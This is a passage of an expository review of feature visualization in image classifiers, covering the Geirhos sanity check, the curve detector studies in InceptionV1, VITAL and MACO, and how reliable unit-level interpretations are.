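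In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel's output in an ordinary ResNet-50 to zero, one channel at a time, and measured how much the network's performance changed on each photograph in a test set. On average, the 0.2 percent of photographs that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only about 1.5 percent of its total effect. The top 10 percent accounted for 31 percent, and the top half for 77 percent. Strongly activating photographs therefore matter more than others, but most of a channel's effect comes from photographs outside its top examples.

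Oikarinen and Weng studied units' responses to photographs rather than synthetic images. One unit in a late layer responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower levels it responded to dog-like animals. Another responded to different kinds of birds at different levels, so its peak gives a fair idea of the unit. The first unit is a naturally occurring example of the problem in the theorems, because its peak doesn't reveal its response to dog-like animals.

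### Simpler units, or more than a peak

If guarantees require simple functions, units that behave more simply should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which they had human accuracy scores. For each unit, they started the search from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. The gradient of an affine function never changes direction, so a small angle suggests the unit is close to linear in that region.

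Units with smaller angles at the very beginning of the search were easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001), but the relationship weakened when the group included all 512 steps. A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line between its first and last images, showed no relationship with interpretability (correlation 0.02, p = 0.86). The group calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right because only one of two reasonable measures tracked interpretability, and it did so clearly only over the first few steps. Testing whether linearity makes units easier to understand would require training a network to have more linear units.

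The alternative is to stop relying on the maximum. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes explaining a unit by a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) its activation. The method looks for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while reaching a chosen average activation. The solution is

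q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where β sets how strongly the distribution favors high activations, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Images with moderate activations remain in the distribution, with less weight than they would have if they activated the unit strongly.

This avoids the problem in the theorems, at least on paper. Rearranging the formula gives

s(x) = [log(q(x) / p(x)) + log Z] / β

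so anyone who knew p, q and β exactly could work out the activation of every natural image, up to an added constant. Two units with the same peak but different behavior on photographs would have different distributions. In practice a person sees only a handful of images drawn from q, which leaves plenty of room for error. The images also come from a diffusion model, which raises the same doubt as any other learned prior.

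## Measurements on ordinary networks and the circuits researchers' case

Visualizations gave people only modest help in the human experiments, which used unaltered networks. One possible reason is that a network processes a synthetic image differently from a photograph, even when both activate the same unit. Geirhos and colleagues looked for such a difference in an ordinary InceptionV1. They call their test a sanity check because a sound method must pass it, but passing doesn't prove that a method is sound.

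### Activity on the way to the output

The group chose units in the last layer because each stands for a known category. A photograph of a cat activates the "cat" unit through earlier units that respond to things like paws. If a visualization of the "cat" unit explains how this happens, it should activate many of the same earlier units.

To measure the overlap, the group took one layer at a time and ranked its activations from strongest to weakest, first for one image and then for another. Spearman's rank correlation gives the agreement between the two rankings, from 1 for a perfect match to 0 for no relationship. If s is the average correlation for a kind of pair, then the score for a layer is

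score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis compares photographs with visualizations of the same category, s_same compares two photographs of one category, and s_diff compares photographs of different categories. In this layer, a score of 1 means that a cat visualization resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does. A score of 0 means that it resembles the cat photograph no more than an airplane photograph does. With invented values of 0.30 for s_same, 0.20 for s_diff and 0.21 for s_vis, the score would be 0.1.

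InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sublayers, and the group estimated that comparing every pair of photographs from different categories would take about 1,800 years. They instead used ten randomly chosen categories with ten visualizations each, left out photographs the network misclassified, and calculated only a fraction of the possible correlations.

The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, cat photographs were as similar to pictures of pizza as to visualizations of cats. Similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

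### How much a low score proves

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations "do not explain how neural networks process natural images". This conclusion is stronger than their measurement supports, because the correlation describes all the activity in a layer, including activity that has no effect on the "cat" unit. They point out that similar activity in the late layers can come from different paths. By the same reasoning, different activity doesn't prove that the paths to the output are different.

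The zero point is also a problem because it comes from pairs of photographs. Even photographs of a cat and an airplane share features such as natural colors and a main object near the middle of the frame, and a visualization lacks many of these. A cat visualization could therefore activate some of the right units, lose about as much similarity by not looking like a photograph, and score near 0. A fourth comparison, which the published check lacks, would help separate these effects by testing whether cat photographs are closer to cat visualizations than to airplane visualizations. If they are, the visualizations carry information about the category even in layers with low scores.

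The similarity measure also depends on position. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions, so a paw on the left and a paw on the right count as activity in different places. This also lowers the similarity between two photographs, but it may affect visualizations more because they often repeat a motif across the whole frame.

A defender of the method could also say that a picture meant to isolate a feature should differ from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for the early layers, where edges and textures may differ, but they expect similarity in the middle and later layers, which the 2017 article describes as responding to object parts and complex concepts. This is a good answer, because a picture of a cat that doesn't activate the units for cat parts can hardly explain how the network recognizes cats. But the correlation is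 computed over the whole layer, so it doesn't show whether those particular units were active.

An anonymous reviewer asked whether visualizations fail only because they are unfamiliar to the network. The group recalculated s_same and s_diff with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has ImageNet's categories, and NINCO, which has none of them. Photographs from the same category in these sets were still much more alike than photographs and visualizations were, except in the last few layers. Moderate unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, although the group acknowledges that visualizations may be much stranger to the network than anything in NINCO.

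This control has a gap because it compares unfamiliar photographs with each other rather than with familiar ones. Two pencil sketches of cats might produce similar activity even if neither produces activity like that of a cat photograph. Comparing ImageNet-V2 photographs with ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same category would have been closer to the original test. Even if visualizations fail because they are extremely strange to the network, a researcher who wants to explain how the network handles photographs would still need a reason to think that visualizations show this.

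The check covered one network, one visualization method and only last-layer units. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that its result may explain why people learn more from photographs, but the human experiments mostly concerned units inside the network, which the check didn't cover. A misleading picture could also pass the check. If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, and a unit responded only to the grass, a realistic visualization of a cow on grass would produce natural-looking activity and get a high score, while suggesting that the unit detects cows.

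Given this result, nobody can assume that a last-layer visualization activates the network in the way a photograph does, and anyone who relies on this has to show that it's true.

### Seven arguments for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply, although Geirhos's group thanks Olah for discussion and feedback, and Zimmermann and colleagues thank him for comments. The fullest statement of the circuits researchers' position is about three years older than the check.

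In the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues tried to persuade skeptics that some units detect what they appear to detect. Their main example is a family of units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit prefers a different orientation. The essay gives seven arguments that these units really are curve detectors, and feature visualization is only one of them:

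1. Visualizations of the units reliably show curves, which the essay takes to establish a causal link.
2. The photographs that activate a unit most contain curves at the expected angle. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted curves.
3. Artificial drawings of curves activate the units, while straight lines and sharp corners don't activate them strongly.
4. When the researchers rotate a photograph of a curve, the activation of one unit fades and that of the next unit in the family rises.
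5. The weights leading into the units form a recognizable procedure for detecting curves.
6. The later units that use their output respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Weights that the researchers set by hand, following the same procedure, produce units that behave much like the originals.

These arguments make up for each other's weaknesses. For instance, a visualization shows only what activates a unit most strongly, but the second argument includes photographs that activate it moderately. Photographs can mislead because curves may be correlated with other things in the image, but a researcher who draws the curves controls what else is there. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that even all seven arguments together don't rule out some rare second kind of image that also activates the units.

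Cammarata, Goh and colleagues published the measurements the same year in *Curve Detectors* (2020). They themselves raised the critics' main worry, that a unit might behave quite differently below its highest activations, so they studied one unit, number 379, across its whole range of activations.

Unit 379 is active in only 11 percent of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. The four groups were clear curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle, and images with no curve. When the unit was strongly active, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. But strong activations were so rare that most images labeled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all. The team attributed this at least partly to labeling errors, which matter more when clear curves are rare.

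The team multiplied each activation a by its probability p(a) to judge which activations matter, so an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand images counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total, which fits a curve detector but leaves the other 45 percent to be explained.

*Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labeling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. To support this, the team made pictures of the features in the previous layer that had influenced the unit, which showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The team suggested that the unit might be better than a person at seeing curves. But the pictures are a kind of feature visualization, so a reader who distrusts the method has little reason to accept them as evidence.

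The drawings are more convincing. The best artificial curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and their angle and curvature were much the same as in the unit's visualization. The unit responded to curves of many sizes, whatever their color, and responded more strongly as the team gradually rounded an angle into a curve. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and the team described the units as fragile.

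The strongest evidence comes from the weights. Smaller curve detectors in the previous layer feed into those in mixed3b through grids of weights. Where the two detectors respond to the same angle, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, so the later unit adds up small pieces of curve at the right places. The weights from detectors for the opposite angle are negative. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by much the same group, describes artificial curve detectors that the researchers built on these principles. These responded to drawn curves roughly as the trained units did across a range of sizes and angles, although they handled changes in color and texture less well. A badly mistaken account of the trained units seems unlikely to have produced a working copy.

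### Beyond curves

This work answers some of the criticism. The theorems concern someone who knows only a unit's extremes, but the curve researchers also had hundreds of photographs at many levels of activation, drawings they could vary one property at a time, and the weights. They could read from the weights how each unit computes its activation, so they didn't have to infer it from a synthetic image. For these ten units, the visualizations seem to have been right.

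That doesn't show how often visualizations are right elsewhere. The team picked curve detectors partly because curves are easy to draw and only a few layers separate the units from the image. For a unit in a higher layer that responded to dog heads at any angle, Olah and colleagues proposed using a 3D model to produce test images, and they admitted that some of their methods take a lot of effort for such units.

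One layer later, in mixed4a, unit 406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles for no obvious reason. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The researchers therefore thought it was better described as a detector for tilted circles, which a reader would have missed by looking only at its response to curves.

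Wrong names for neurons matter because circuits research builds on them. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes reverse engineering a network as first understanding the neurons correctly, then the weights that connect them. A positive weight from a supposed wheel detector to a car detector means one thing if the first neuron does detect wheels, and another if it responds to any dark ring. Polysemantic units make this worse, because if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

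Time is another obstacle. Cammarata's team expected to understand the curve family in a week and spent months on it. Nobody could study every unit in a large network that closely, and in practice a researcher often has only a visualization and a few photographs. *Zoom In* calls this combination "already quite a strong argument", and *Curve Detectors* adds that researchers can usually see a family's main function at a glance. The circuits researchers and their critics disagree mainly about how far to trust such quick judgments. The months of work on curves confirmed a first impression, but the curve family was unusually easy to recognize. In the human experiments, which mostly used randomly chosen units, first impressions were much less reliable.

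### Using the pictures in practice

On a conference poster about their work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. For example, a visualization might suggest that a unit detects curves. A researcher could then test the prediction that rotating a photograph by 90 degrees will switch the unit off. The curve studies followed much the same procedure, although the circuits researchers give the first picture more weight as evidence.

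Like Olah's group before them, the critics recommend combining visualizations with other methods, including dataset examples, but they warn that the combination may still be unreliable. Silent units, which they hid in networks to fake visualizations, could also corrupt dataset examples if they became active above, say, the 95th percentile of responses to photographs. The top photographs would then show something other than what the unit usually responds to. They would still pass the sanity check automatically, because the network processes them like any other photographs.

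Geirhos and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run the check. They tested only the 2017 method, so their results don't show how newer ones would do. MACO, a magnitude-constrained method from 2023, keeps the image's mix of fine and coarse detail realistic. This might bring activity in early layers closer to normal, but it doesn't directly control activity in the middle layers. *VITAL* found that MACO's pictures of whole categories often repeat the same pattern.

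*VITAL* goes further and works directly on the activations. For each channel in a chosen layer, the program sorts the activations from all positions in the image, then adjusts the image to bring the sorted list closer to the one real photographs produce. If real photographs activate an "eye" channel strongly in only two places, an image covered in eyes won't match. The eyes can be anywhere in the image, because sorting discards their positions.

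A method like this should score better on the check almost automatically, so a good score is less informative. A fairer test would use layers that the program didn't match. This is possible because the researchers found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet-50 was enough to produce good pictures.

*VITAL* also tries to deal with the cow-on-grass problem. Grass often appears behind birds, so photographs that activate a beak detector will activate grass channels too. *VITAL* therefore weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit under study. If the estimates are right, this removes the grass from the beak detector's picture, and it would likewise remove the cow from a grass detector's. The result depends on a second interpretability method, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many methods for estimating which parts of an image matter have failed sanity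 checks of their own.

Since these debates began, researchers have increasingly looked for features in combinations of units instead of single units. *Zoom In* already defined a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer, and researchers now use sparse autoencoders to search for such directions automatically. In the early layers of InceptionV1, they have split some polysemantic units into parts that are easier to interpret. They have also found additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the known ones, so even the network's most carefully studied family was incomplete when researchers looked only at single units. Cleaner features remove one reason a picture can mislead, but a synthetic picture of a clean feature can still activate the network in an unnatural way.

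Research on language models depends much less on synthetic inputs. Text consists of separate words and word fragments, so a program can't adjust it in small steps as it can pixels. Researchers usually search a large body of text for the passages that activate a feature most. These passages are ordinary inputs, so the sanity check has little bearing on them. The argument about extremes still applies, but so does the remedy in *Curve Detectors*, which is to sample examples from the whole range of activations and label them without seeing how strongly each one activated the feature.
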